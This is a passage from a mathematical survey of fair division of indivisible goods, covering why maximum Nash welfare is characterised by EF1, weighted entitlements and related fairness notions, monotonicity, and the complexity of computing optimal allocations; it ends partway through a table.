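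His argument needs only two agents. They share 2*k* ordinary goods, worth *y* each to agent 1 and *z* each to agent 2, and one extra good that is worth nothing to agent 1 and slightly less than *z* to agent 2. The extra good goes to agent 2, since *f* is increasing. EF1 then forces an even split of the ordinary goods. An agent 1 with only $k-1$ of them would envy agent 2 by two goods, and for an agent 2 with only $k-1$ the extra good would not quite make up the difference. So moving an ordinary good from agent 2 to agent 1 cannot raise the score. As the value of the extra good approaches *z*, this becomes

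$$f((k+1)y) - f(ky) \le f((k+1)z) - f(kz).$$

Since *y* and *z* were arbitrary, the opposite inequality holds too. Going from *k* goods to $k+1$ therefore adds the same amount to the score no matter how much each good is worth, so equal percentage gains count equally. Only $f(x) = a \ln x + b$ with $a > 0$ has this property.

Additive rules exclude functions such as the sum plus a bonus for the worst-off agent. Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, closed this gap. With a similar extra good they showed that any welfare function *f* that guarantees EF1 must satisfy

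$$f\big((k+1)x_1,\ kx_2,\ x_3, \ldots\big) = f\big(kx_1,\ (k+1)x_2,\ x_3, \ldots\big).$$

Multiplying agent 1's utility by $(k+1)/k$ and dividing agent 2's by the same factor therefore leaves the score unchanged. Every fraction above 1 is a product of such factors (for example, 5/3 is 5/4 times 4/3), and continuity extends the result to irrational factors, so the score can depend only on the product of the utilities.

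### Allowing envy up to *k* goods

These theorems did not rule out a rule slightly less fair than MNW, such as one that guarantees envy-freeness up to two or three goods. An allocation is envy-free up to *k* goods (EF*k*) if, for any two agents *i* and *j*, removing at most *k* goods from *j*'s bundle ends *i*'s envy. It is proportional up to *k* goods (PROP*k*) if every agent could reach $1/n$ of her value for all the goods by adding at most *k* goods to her bundle.

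EF*k* implies PROP*k*. Let *b* be agent *i*'s value for the *k* best goods she does not have. Under EF*k* she values each other bundle at no more than $u_i + b$. Her value for all the goods is therefore at most $nu_i + (n-1)b$, so $u_i + b$ is at least $1/n$ of that value. PROP*k* can be very weak. If two agents share 200 identical goods, giving all of them to one agent satisfies PROP100.

Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) proved in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that, for any number of agents and any fixed *k*, MNW is the only welfarist rule that guarantees EF*k*, and the only one that guarantees PROP*k*, even if all the goods are identical. The extra good used in older proofs does not help when *k* exceeds 1, so their proof uses many small goods.

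Suppose *n* agents share *nL* identical goods, and let $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ be any list of positive utilities. If agent *i* values each good at $x_i/L$, an equal share of *L* goods gives her utility $x_i$. PROP*k* requires every agent to get at least $L-k$ goods, so no agent can get more than $L+(n-1)k$. With two agents, $k = 3$ and $L = 1{,}000$, each gets between 997 and 1,003 goods. As *L* grows, the utilities of the chosen allocation approach *x*.

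The rule could have divided the goods in any other proportions. Let *y* be another list of positive utilities, and give agent *i* about $L\,y_i/x_i$ goods. This uses up all the goods exactly when the ratios $y_i/x_i$ average 1. The rule did not rank that division above the one it chose, so in the limit

$$f(x) \ge f(y) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{y_i}{x_i} = 1.$$

A change in which the percentage gains and losses cancel never raises the score, so proportional fairness follows from a condition about counting goods.

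Now make many small changes of this kind in a row. Raise agent 1's utility by a small percentage and lower agent 2's by the same percentage, then do it again from the new position. The score never rises along the way. A hundred steps of 0.693 per cent multiply agent 1's utility by 1.995 and agent 2's by 0.499, and with more and smaller steps the factors approach 2 and 1/2. In general, *S* steps of size $s/S$ give

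$$\Big(1+\frac{s}{S}\Big)^S \to e^s, \qquad \Big(1-\frac{s}{S}\Big)^S \to e^{-s}.$$

So multiplying one utility and dividing another by the same factor does not raise the score. Undoing the change does not raise it either, so the score must stay the same.

Any two lists of utilities with the same product therefore have the same score. To get from (2, 6, 4) to (4, 4, 3), for example, we double the first utility and halve the last, which gives (4, 6, 2), then multiply the second by 2/3 and the last by 3/2. So the score is an increasing function of the product.

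The theorem assumes that *f* is continuous and strictly increasing where all utilities are positive. Both limits in the proof depend on continuity. Yuen and Suksompong point out that if *f* did not have to be strictly increasing, a constant function would partly qualify, because every allocation would maximize it and some allocations are EF1. The theorem covers only problems in which all agents can have positive utility at once, because MNW needs an extra step in other problems.

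The number *k* may depend on the number of agents, so allowing more envy in larger groups does not help. Letting *k* grow with the number of goods would not help either, provided it grows more slowly than that number, since the chosen utilities would still approach *x*.

### Whole numbers

The proofs use goods of any size and values that differ by any factor, whereas Spliddit's users can assign only whole points.

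For whole-number utilities, Montanari, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness for Submodular Valuations*, define harmonic welfare as the sum of the agents' scores

$$H_u = 1 + \frac12 + \cdots + \frac1u, \qquad H_0 = 0.$$

With additive utilities and equal weights, they proved, every allocation that maximises it is EF1. Suppose agent *i* envies agent *j* whichever good *g* we remove from *j*'s bundle $A_j$. In whole numbers, *i* is then at least one full point short. Moving *g* to *i* cannot raise harmonic welfare. A stretch of the harmonic series differs a little from the matching logarithm, and the spare point covers the difference, so for every good in $A_j$ that *i* wants,

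$$\frac{v_j(g)}{v_j(A_j)} > \frac{v_i(g)}{v_i(A_j)}.$$

Each such good would make up a larger fraction of the bundle's value for *j* than for *i*. That is impossible, because *i*'s fractions add up to 1 and *j*'s to at most 1.

Maximising harmonic welfare can also give a much higher total utility than the MNW rule. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, give an example much like the ten-agent one from Bei and colleagues. In it, the MNW rule has to give each agent the good with her own number. With ten agents, agent 1 values only good 1, at 10, and every other agent *i* values good $i-1$ at 9 and good *i* at 1. The MNW utilities are one 10 and nine 1s, for a total of 19. Maximising harmonic welfare leaves agent 2 with nothing, but gives agents 3 to 9 a utility of 9 each and agents 1 and 10 a utility of 10 each, for a total of 83. Both allocations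 are EF1. Agent 2 gets one point less in the second, which seems a small loss if the points are comparable at all.

The weakness of harmonic welfare is that the allocation maximizing it can change with the unit of value. Suppose agent 1 values three goods at 0, 4 and 4, and agent 2 values them at 1.9, 2 and 2. Under the natural extension of $H_u$ to fractions, harmonic welfare is highest when agent 1 gets goods 2 and 3 and agent 2 gets good 1. Removing either of agent 1's goods leaves one that agent 2 values at 2, more than the 1.9 agent 2 has, so EF1 fails. If every value is multiplied by ten, harmonic welfare is highest when each agent gets one of goods 2 and 3.

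Celine, Suksompong and Yuen found other additive rules that guarantee EF1 when all values are whole numbers. Rules in one family maximise the sum of $\ln(u_i + c)$ for a constant *c* between 0 and 1. Setting $c = 1$ is the same as adding 1 to everyone's utility and then maximising the product. The guarantee fails when *c* is above 1.

| Values allowed | Additive welfarist rules that guarantee EF1 |
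|---|---|
| Any | MNW only |
| Identical goods | MNW only |
| Two possible values for a good, the same two for everyone | MNW only |
| Same total for every agent, three or more agents | MNW only |
| Same total for both of two agents | MNW, power means with *p* below 0, and others; full list unknown |
| Whole numbers | MNW, harmonic welfare, $\ln(u+c)$ with *c* from 0 to 1, and others; full list unknown |
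| Only 0 and 1 | Every rule whose *f* is strictly concave on whole numbers |

When all values are 0 or 1, maximizing the sum of square roots is as fair as maximizing the product, but this fails for larger whole numbers. Suppose two identical goods are worth 1 each to one agent and 6 each to the other. The sum of square roots favors giving both to the second agent, which scores $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$, over splitting them, which scores $1 + \sqrt6 \approx 3.45$.

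### Putting everyone on the same scale

Power means caused trouble in the opening example because the agents' utilities were on different scales. Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, therefore divide each agent's utility by her value for all the goods before taking the power mean. With additive utilities, setting $p = 1$ then gives Peitler's relative utilitarian rule.

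If the goods are divisible, the normalised power mean gives every agent at least $1/n$ of her value for all the goods when $p \le 0$, but for every $p > 0$ there are cases where it does not. For example, Ana and Ben both value their two goods at 10 in total, and Ben gets at least 5 at every $p \le 0$ but only 4 at $p = 1/2$. For $p < 0$, the best allocation is again a market equilibrium, but with unequal budgets. Agent *i*'s budget is proportional to $\tilde u_i^{\,p}$, where $\tilde u_i$ is the fraction of her total value that she ends up with, so agents with smaller fractions have larger budgets. With three or more agents, these unequal budgets can cause envy.

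With two agents and indivisible goods, every $p \le 0$ guarantees EF1 and Pareto optimality. This does not contradict Yuen and Suksompong's theorem, which also covers two agents, because the rule is not welfarist. Its normalised score uses each agent's value for all the goods, including those she does not receive.

With three or more agents, normalising is not enough. A version of Eckart and colleagues' counterexample has seven goods and 700 points per agent.

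| | Each of goods 1 to 6 | Good 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 658 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 700 |

Good 7 has to go to agent 3, who would otherwise have nothing. At $p = -1$, the best division of the other six goods gives one to agent 1 and five to agent 2. Agent 1 then has 100 points, and one more good would bring her to only 200, which is less than a third of 700, so the allocation fails PROP1 as well as EF1. This happens because good 7 makes up most of agent 2's normalised total, which leaves her values for the other goods tiny beside agent 1's. Maximising the product gives agents 1 and 2 three goods each, and it needs no normalising because rescaling an agent's values doesn't change which allocation is best.

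Normalising helps most with chores, where agents have costs instead of values. Eckart and colleagues prove that no welfarist rule can guarantee EF*k* for chores, for any *k*, even approximately, to within any fixed factor. For two agents, minimising the normalised power mean of costs with $p \ge 2$ does guarantee EF1 and Pareto optimality. With two or more agents, the guarantee fails whenever *p* is below the number of agents.

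### Rules that use more than utilities

The uniqueness theorems compare MNW only with other welfarist rules. Taking turns also guarantees EF1 and needs only each agent's ranking of the goods, but it does not guarantee Pareto optimality. Suksompong notes that a procedure based on market prices, which Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish published in 2018, guarantees both properties and has a better bound on its running time than MNW. A rule could even satisfy both by picking an arbitrary allocation that has them in each problem, since both properties concern one problem at a time.

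The case for the product therefore depends on why someone would want a welfarist rule. Such a rule measures how good an outcome is with a single number that people can check and explain, and it is almost automatically Pareto optimal. For anyone who wants this and has no common unit for the agents' values, the theorems show that the product is the only choice. They are much less decisive on a site like Spliddit, where values are whole numbers and harmonic welfare and $\ln(u+1)$ give the same guarantee. These two functions stay close to the logarithm except when someone has only a few points, which is also where the product's avoidance of leaving anyone at zero is hardest to defend.

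Singling out MNW among all rules requires axioms that relate a rule's outcomes on different problems. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations: Characterizations*, found a set of such axioms for the case where all values are 0 or 1. Their example has eight goods, of which agent 1 wants the first four and agent 2 the last six. MNW gives each agent four goods. Giving agent 1 the first two goods and agent 2 the other six is also envy-free and Pareto optimal, so these two properties alone do not single out MNW.

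They prove that a rule must maximise Nash welfare if it guarantees EF1, never rewards lying, and meets three further conditions. First, relabelling the goods must not change anyone's utility. Second, the rule must give out exactly the goods that somebody wants. Third, if an agent stops wanting a good that she did not get, the allocation must stay the same. The second and third conditions together imply Pareto optimality. If an agent held a good that only others wanted, and those others stopped wanting it, the third condition would require her to keep it, but the second forbids giving out a good that nobody wants. If any one of the five conditions is dropped, other rules satisfy the remaining four.

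With these values, leximin, maximising the product and every additive rule with a strictly concave *f* choose the same allocations, so the result supports all of them equally. It does not hold for additive utilities in general, because agents can then sometimes gain by lying under the MNW rule.

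## Unequal entitlements and indivisible goods

Maximising the product of utilities always gives EF1 when entitlements are equal. When they are unequal, EF1 has to be redefined, and several reasonable definitions conflict with one another.

### Envy per unit of entitlement

Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, imagine three investors in a building. Alice paid three fifths of the cost, and Bob and Charlie paid one fifth each. Alice has no complaint against Bob if she values her share of the building's use at least three times as much as his. In general, agent *i*'s weighted envy towards agent *j* is

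$$\frac{v_i(A_j)}{w_j} - \frac{v_i(A_i)}{w_i},$$

or zero if this is negative. An allocation is weighted envy-free if nobody has any weighted envy. It is weighted proportional if each agent *i* gets at least the fraction $w_i$ of her value for all the goods.

When goods are indivisible, there is often no weighted envy-free allocation, so the definitions relax the condition by one good. We can either remove a good *g* from the envied bundle or add a copy of *g* to the envious agent's bundle. The two are equivalent when the weights are equal. If the weights are 1 and 100 and each good is worth 1, removing a good from the heavier agent's bundle reduces the lighter agent's envy by only 0.01, while adding a copy to the lighter agent's bundle reduces it by 1.

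Chakraborty and colleagues call an allocation strongly weighted envy-free up to one good (WEF1) if removing one good always ends the envy. It is weakly so (WWEF1) if either removing or copying one good does. For additive utilities, the weak form allows envy of up to

$$\frac{v_i(g)}{\min(w_i, w_j)}.$$

*Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* places both operations on one scale. An allocation satisfies WEF(*x*, *y*) if, for any agents *i* and *j* where *j* has at least one good, some good *g* in *j*'s bundle satisfies

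$$\frac{v_i(A_i) + y\,v_i(g)}{w_i} \ge \frac{v_i(A_j) - x\,v_i(g)}{w_j}.$$

WEF(1, 0) is the strong form, and WEF(0, 1) allows only copying. Larger values of *x* favour lighter agents. The matching notion of proportionality, WPROP(*x*, *y*), requires that for some good *g* outside agent *i*'s bundle

$$v_i(A_i) \ge w_i\,v_i(G) - (w_i\,n\,x + y)\,v_i(g),$$

where *G* is the set of all *n* agents' goods together. If the weights are equal and $x + y = 1$, these conditions reduce to EF1 and PROP1 whatever the value of *x*.

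With unequal weights, each *x* gives a different condition. Suppose ten identical goods go to ten agents, one with a weight of 0.91 and nine with 0.01 each. WEF(1, 0) requires every agent to get one good, because if one agent had nothing, another would have at least two, and the first would still envy the second after one good was removed. WPROP(0, 1) requires the agent with the largest weight to get at least 9.1 − 1 = 8.1 goods, which means at least nine. No allocation satisfies both conditions. For any two different values of *x*, there are cases where no allocation satisfies both versions of WPROP(*x*, 1 − *x*), and the same is true of WEF(*x*, 1 − *x*).

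### What the weighted product guarantees

The maximum weighted Nash welfare (MWNW) rule extends the MNW rule by maximising the weighted product of utilities. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, with additive utilities, its allocations are always Pareto optimal and satisfy weak weighted envy-freeness up to one item (WWEF1).

The proof follows the one for equal weights. Suppose all utilities are positive and agent *i*'s envy of agent *j* violates the weak form. Among the goods in *j*'s bundle that *i* wants, take the good *g* with the lowest ratio $v_j(g)/v_i(g)$ and move it to *i*. This multiplies the weighted product by

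$$(1+a)^{w_i}(1-b)^{w_j}, \qquad a = \frac{v_i(g)}{v_i(A_i)}, \quad b = \frac{v_j(g)}{v_j(A_j)}.$$

If *i* has the larger weight, the $w_j$-th root of this factor is $(1+a)^{w_i/w_j}(1-b)$. By Bernoulli's inequality, $(1+a)^r \ge 1 + ra$ when $r \ge 1$, so the root is at least

$$\Big(1 + \frac{w_i}{w_j}\,a\Big)(1-b),$$

and this exceeds 1 because *i* still envies *j* after we remove *g*. The move would therefore raise the product, which contradicts the assumption that it was highest. If *i* has the smaller weight, Bernoulli's inequality applies to the other factor, and the argument works only if *i*'s envy also survives copying *g*. This is why the theorem gives lighter agents only the weak form towards heavier ones.

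The strong form can fail with two agents and identical goods. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, there are ten goods and the weights are 1/7 and 6/7, so the rule maximises $u_1 u_2^6$. Agent 1 gets one good, because this yields $1 \times 9^6 = 531{,}441$, while giving her two yields $2 \times 8^6 = 524{,}288$. Her utility per unit of weight is 7, while agent 2's is about 8.2 even after we remove two of agent 2's nine goods. For any number *c*, a similar example exists where removing *c* goods is not enough.

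This failure is less serious than it looks, because agent 1 is entitled to 1.43 goods and one good is a reasonable rounding. Removing several goods does not eliminate the envy because each counts for so little in a bundle whose owner has a large weight.

In the more troubling example with ten agents, any allocation with a positive product gives each agent exactly one good, so the agent with a weight of 0.91 gets a tenth of the goods. Both the weak and strong forms hold, because removing another agent's only good leaves nothing to envy. But WPROP(*x*, 1 − *x*) requires the agent with a weight of 0.91 to get at least $8.1(1-x)$ goods, which is more than one whenever *x* is below about 0.88.

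With more agents, the same construction violates WPROP(*x*, 1 − *x*) for any *x* below 1, and the case with weights of 1/7 and 6/7 violates it for $x = 1$. So for every *x* from 0 to 1, there is an instance with identical goods in which every MWNW allocation violates WPROP(*x*, 1 − *x*) and therefore WEF(*x*, 1 − *x*).

Ana and Ben's two goods show the same insensitivity to weights. If the goods are indivisible and Ana's weight is *w*, the rule compares (9, 4) with (1, 6), since the other two allocations leave someone with nothing. It gives good 1 to Ben only if

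$$6^{1-w} > 9^w\,4^{1-w}, \quad \text{that is, if } w < \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 1.5 + \ln 9} \approx 0.156.$$

Ana therefore gets the good that both value most, even though her weight is only 0.2. That good makes up nine tenths of her total value. Ben, whose weight is 0.8, gets four tenths of his total value.

### Why the first good counts for so much

The cause is the logarithm. If all goods are identical and worth 1, giving one more to an agent who has *t* goods raises the score by

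$$w_i \ln\frac{t+1}{t}.$$

If goods are equally valuable, an agent's second good raises the weighted sum of log utilities by 0.69 times her weight, her third by 0.41 times and her fourth by 0.29 times. The gain from her first good is infinite, so no difference in weights can outweigh it. This problem disappears when goods are divisible, because an agent with a small weight can hold a tenth of a good, and the marginal gains are equal across agents when their shares are proportional to their weights.

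After the first good, the increments are close to $1/(t+\tfrac12)$, which is 0.67, 0.40 and 0.29 for $t = 1, 2, 3$. These are the priorities in Webster's method, a standard way of dividing parliamentary seats among states. When the goods are identical, maximizing the weighted product is therefore nearly Webster's method with a guaranteed first seat. It can even favour a heavy agent. Suppose one agent has a weight of 1/2, ten others have 1/20 each, and there are 24 goods. The heavy agent is entitled to 12 goods but gets 14, while each of the others is entitled to 1.2 and gets one.

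When goods differ, the weighted Nash rule may give an agent with a small weight only a good that is almost worthless to her. Suppose agent 1 has a weight of 0.1 and values three goods at 1, 400 and 400, while agent 2 has a weight of 0.9 and values them at 0, 1 and 1. The rule maximises $u_1 u_2^9$, which is $1 \times 2^9 = 512$ if agent 1 gets only the first good and $401 \times 1^9 = 401$ if she also gets one of the others. She therefore gets only the first good, for a utility of 1 out of 801, although her proportional share is about 80.

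Versions of this example with smaller weights show that the rule guarantees no fixed fraction of the normalised maximin share, which is an agent's ordinary maximin share times $n\,w_i$. With two agents and equal weights, the rule guarantees each agent 0.618 of this share. With unequal weights, the strong form of WEF1 guarantees $1/n$ of it, and no rule can guarantee more.

The rule's behaviour can still be defended on the ground that nobody with a valid claim should get nothing while others get several goods. The United States, for example, gives even its smallest state a seat in the House of Representatives. The strong form of WEF1 also requires one good each in the ten-agent example, so anyone who accepts that axiom has little reason to object to that outcome.

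Chakraborty and colleagues add an argument for cases where each weight is the number of people in a group. If all goods are identical and there is one for each person, the weighted product is highest when each group gets as many goods as it has members.

How convincing this is depends on what the weights mean. A guaranteed first good seems right when districts share medical equipment that each of them needs, but wrong when the weights record money invested, because an investor who paid 91 per cent of the cost would get the same as partners who paid 1 per cent each.

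### Other rules and what they give up

One alternative is to let agents take turns, with heavier agents picking more often. Count the goods *t* that each agent already holds. If the next pick goes to whoever has the lowest ratio

$$\frac{t + 1 - x}{w_i},$$

the result always satisfies WEF(*x*, 1 − *x*). At $x = 1$ this is the procedure with which Chakraborty and colleagues first obtained the strong form.

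They explain that case with buckets of water. To check whether Ben envies Ana, suppose Ben gets a full one-litre bucket each time he picks, and Ana gets an empty bucket of $w_{\text{Ben}}/w_{\text{Ana}}$ litres each time she picks after her first turn. Ben may pour water only into buckets that Ana receives later, because he values each good he picks at least as much as anything still available. Ana picks again only when Ben has picked often enough, in proportion to their weights, to fill all her buckets. So without her first good, Ana's bundle is worth no more to Ben per unit of weight than his own.

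Political parties in Northern Ireland and Denmark have divided ministries by picking in turn. The procedure is quick, and agents need not reveal their values, but, as with equal weights, the result may not be Pareto optimal.

Chakraborty and colleagues achieve the strong form together with Pareto optimality by adapting a market-price method of Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish. Each agent holds only goods that give her the most value for money, which ensures Pareto optimality. The algorithm moves goods from agents who spend a lot per unit of weight to agents who spend little, and raises the prices of the low spenders' goods. It stops when spending per unit of weight is equal up to one good.

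Each agent's own goods give her the best value for money, so equal spending also limits her envy. The running time grows with the size of the numbers in the problem, though a simpler method is fast for two agents. This approach lacks a score that people can check. It also fails WPROP1, as every rule with the strong form must, and an agent may need up to $n-1$ further goods to reach her proportional share.

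A third option keeps a welfare function but replaces the logarithm. Montanari and colleagues define weighted harmonic welfare for whole-number utilities as

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\Big(\frac{1}{1-x} + \frac{1}{2-x} + \cdots + \frac{1}{u_i-x}\Big), \qquad 0 \le x < 1,$$

where an agent with zero utility contributes zero. At $x = 0$ these are the ordinary harmonic numbers. If every value is 0 or 1 and agents receive only goods they want, an allocation that maximises this sum satisfies WEF(*x*, 1 − *x*). To see why, suppose *i* wants a good that *j* holds. Moving it cannot raise the score, so

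$$\frac{w_i}{u_i + 1 - x} \le \frac{w_j}{u_j - x}, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad \frac{u_i + 1 - x}{w_i} \ge \frac{u_j - x}{w_j}.$$

Agent *i* values *j*'s bundle at no more than $u_j$, so this implies the condition. The first good now adds a finite amount, so a large enough weight can outweigh it. This change gives up scale invariance, and the proof for unequal weights does not cover larger whole numbers.

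*Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* proposes a weighted egalitarian rule instead. It subtracts each agent's weight from the fraction of her total value that she gets, and applies leximin to the differences. With identical goods, this rule guarantees that each agent gets her entitlement rounded up or down, which none of the other rules here does.

| Rule | Heaviest agent's goods when entitled to 9.1 of 10 | Heaviest agent's goods when entitled to 12 of 24 |
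|---|---|---|
| MWNW | 1 | 14 |
| Picking in turn, *x* = 1 | 1 | 10 or 11 |
| Picking in turn or harmonic welfare, *x* = 1/2 | 10 | 14 |
| Picking in turn or harmonic welfare, *x* = 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Weighted egalitarian | 9 or 10 | 12 |

The choice matters less when there are many goods. Manurangsi, Suksompong and Yokoyama (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Weighted Fair Division*, draw each agent's value for each good at random and keep the ratio between weights bounded. Once the number of goods is of order $n \log n/\log\log n$, where *n* is the number of agents, the probability that picking in turn with $x = 1$ leaves no weighted envy approaches 1 as *n* grows. If the average value is 1/2, weighted proportionality may need up to about 2*n* goods, compared with *n* when weights are equal.

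Weights cause more trouble when utilities are not additive. Suppose agent 1, with weight 1, values each of six goods at 1, while agent 2, with weight 2, can use only one good. If agent 1 gets two or more goods, agent 2 envies her even after we remove or copy one. If agent 1 gets one or none, she envies agent 2 even after the same change. No allocation of all six goods therefore satisfies even the weak form, although agent 2's envy is hard to take seriously once she has everything she can use. Montanari and colleagues prove that MWNW still satisfies a weak, weighted form of marginal EF1 for submodular utilities.

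### When a larger weight hurts

Raising an agent's weight should never leave her worse off, a property that *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division* (Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2021) calls weight-monotonicity. The paper finds that maximum weighted Nash welfare (MWNW) satisfies it for any number of agents, while turn-taking procedures based on five traditional methods of apportioning seats can violate it even with three agents.

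In this example of Jefferson's method, which is picking in turn with $x = 0$, goods 1 to 5 are worth 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 to agent 1. Agent 2 likes good 2 best, then good 4. Agent 3 likes good 3 best, then good 5. With weights in the ratio 1.9 : 1 : 0.8, the agents pick in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1. Agent 1 takes good 1, agent 2 takes good 2, and agent 1 takes good 3. Agent 3 then takes good 5 because good 3 is gone, and agent 1 gets good 4, for a total of 13.

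If agent 1's weight rises to 2.1, the order becomes 1, 1, 2, 3, 1. She takes goods 1 and 2, agent 2 takes good 4, and agent 3 takes good 3. Agent 1 is left with good 5, for a total of 12. Picking earlier got her a slightly better second good, but it led agent 2 to take good 4, which agent 1 would otherwise have taken last.

When the weighted product is maximized, raising an agent's weight does not lower her utility. Let *A* be the best allocation before agent 1's weight rises by *d*, and *B* the best one afterwards, with everyone's utility positive in both. An allocation's score is the logarithm of its weighted product, so the rise adds $d \ln u_1$ to it. *A* scores at least as high as *B* before the rise, and *B* scores at least as high as *A* afterwards. The rise must therefore add at least as much to *B*'s score as to *A*'s, which means agent 1's utility in *B* is at least her utility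 in *A*. The same argument works for weighted harmonic welfare.

The weighted product does worse when goods or agents arrive. As in the mirror example, an extra good can lower someone's utility even when weights are equal. An extra agent can also raise someone's utility. Suppose Ana values a desk at 4 and a lamp at 5, and Ben values the lamp at 5 and a rug at 3. The product is highest when Ana gets the desk and Ben gets the rest, at 4 × 8 = 32 against 9 × 3 = 27. If Carl arrives and wants only the desk, the product is positive only if he gets it and Ana gets the lamp. Her utility then rises from 4 to 5, and Ben's falls from 8 to 3.

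In this example, each good has the same value for everyone who wants it. *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2023) shows that for such utilities the product rule can fail monotonicity both when goods are added and when agents are added, and that agents can gain by lying. Turn-taking based on the five traditional methods satisfies both kinds of monotonicity, as long as agents always pick their favourite good. Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong regard this as an argument for taking turns when entitlements differ.

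The weighted product does not have these defects when all values are 0 or 1. Suksompong and Teh (2022) prove this in *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations* for a weighted form of the rule that Halpern and colleagues studied. The weighted form is still group strategyproof and quick to compute. Adding a good that somebody wants raises exactly one agent's utility, by 1, and leaves everyone else's unchanged, although goods may change hands. Adding an agent never benefits the existing ones. Suksompong and Teh consider the rule a strong candidate for such problems. Their results do not help with proportionality, however, since every value in the ten-agent example is 1.

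### Goods together with chores

Housemates who pay different shares of the rent may have to divide furniture and chores at the same time, and one may enjoy cooking while another dislikes it. The product of their utilities is of little use here, because utilities can be negative and the product of two negative numbers is positive.

Researchers have therefore tried to limit envy directly. When there are chores, WEF1 allows an agent's envy to be eliminated by removing one chore from her own bundle. Earlier work showed that allocations satisfying the strong form of WEF1 always exist for goods alone and for chores alone. *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Teh, 2026) proved that they exist for any mixture of goods and chores and any weights, and gave an algorithm that finds them quickly. The algorithm first combines goods with chores into bundles that some agents are willing to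 take, then assigns the rest in turns.

Requiring WEF1 can eliminate almost all of the achievable total utility, even for two agents with equal weights who agree on which items are goods and value the whole collection at 1. In Teh's series of examples, every item is worth ±1/3 or ±2/3. The highest possible total in the *k*-th example is $(k+4)/3$, while no WEF1 allocation has a total above 5/3. At $k = 26$, these values are 10 and about 1.67. With chores alone, the loss for two such agents is at most a factor of 5/4. For mixtures of goods and chores, it is unknown whether EF1 and Pareto optimality are always compatible, even with equal weights.

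## Finding the best allocation when weights are equal

The guarantees for indivisible goods apply to the allocation with the highest product, and relying on them requires finding that allocation. Four brothers can divide thirty pieces of furniture in about 10^18 ways, too many to check one by one.

### Two identical agents

Suppose two agents both value five goods at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Their utilities add up to 30 however they divide the goods, so the geometric mean depends only on how balanced the allocation is. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) notes that this holds for identical agents in general. The product of their utilities can be at most 15 × 15 = 225, and they can reach it because 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4. If no equal split existed, the best product would be at most 14 × 16 = 224. A method that always finds the highest product can therefore also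 determine whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums.

That question, known as Partition, is NP-hard. A fast method for it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, would yield fast methods for tens of thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a hypothesis written P ≠ NP. It remains unproved, and *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on the blog Computational Complexity, advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

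Partition is a mild obstacle, though. If the values are small whole numbers, a computer can list every total one agent could receive, and if they are large, rounding them first gives an allocation very close to the best. The problem gets harder when there are many agents who value goods differently. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that it stays NP-hard even for small whole numbers like Spliddit's points, and rounding no longer lets a fast algorithm get as close to the optimum as we like.

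### How close a fast algorithm can come

An algorithm has an approximation ratio of 1.5 if the best possible geometric mean is never more than 1.5 times the one it finds. Euiwoong Lee proved in 2017 that the problem is APX-hard for additive utilities, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio arbitrarily close to 1 unless P = NP. His proof ruled out ratios below 1.00008. Jugal Garg, Martin Hoefer and Kurt Mehlhorn later raised this bound to $\sqrt{8/7} \approx 1.069$, also assuming only that P ≠ NP.

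Viswanathan (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP*, raised the limit again, to $\sqrt[3]{81/65} \approx 1.076$. In outline, the construction has one agent for every string of *R* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. There are enough large goods, which every agent wants, for exactly two thirds of the agents. Each small good has value for only four agents. If the first two agents' strings have digits *a* and *b* in some position, the other two have $a+b$ and $a+2b$ there, counting modulo 3, so at least one of the four digits in every position is 0.

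Suppose the large goods go to exactly the agents whose digit in one chosen position is not 0. Every small good still interests at least one agent without a large good, and the remaining third of the agents can share the small goods equally. If the large goods follow no such pattern, the effect is roughly the same as giving them to random agents. All four agents interested in a small good then have large goods with probability $(2/3)^4 = 16/81$, so that fraction of the small goods' value goes to agents who hardly need it. The agents without large goods get at most 65/81 of what they would have had under the pattern. Since they are a third of all agents, the geometric mean falls to at most about $(65/81)^{1/3}$ of its value under the pattern.

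To turn this into a hardness result, Viswanathan assumed the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns a network in which each node gets one of *R* labels, and each link has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. The conjecture says that, for suitable *R*, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labelling satisfies nearly all the links from networks where no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction. In the allocation problem, the chosen digit position corresponds to a label.

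The conjecture has now been proved. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had released a proof found by one of its AI models, along with a version formalised in the proof checker Lean. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) describes the proof as a fast reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, to unique games. Viswanathan's limit of 1.076 therefore now depends only on P ≠ NP, as the older limits do.

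### Easy cases

Some restrictions on the values make the exact optimum easy to find. Halpern and colleagues showed this for values of 0 and 1, the best-known case. Fitzsimmons, Viswanathan and Zick (2024), in *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations*, completed the classification for two possible values and settled every case with three. Scaling all the values does not change which allocation maximizes the product. Only their ratios matter, so we can write two values as whole numbers with no common factor.

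| Values a good can have, the same for all agents | Finding the highest product |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Fast |
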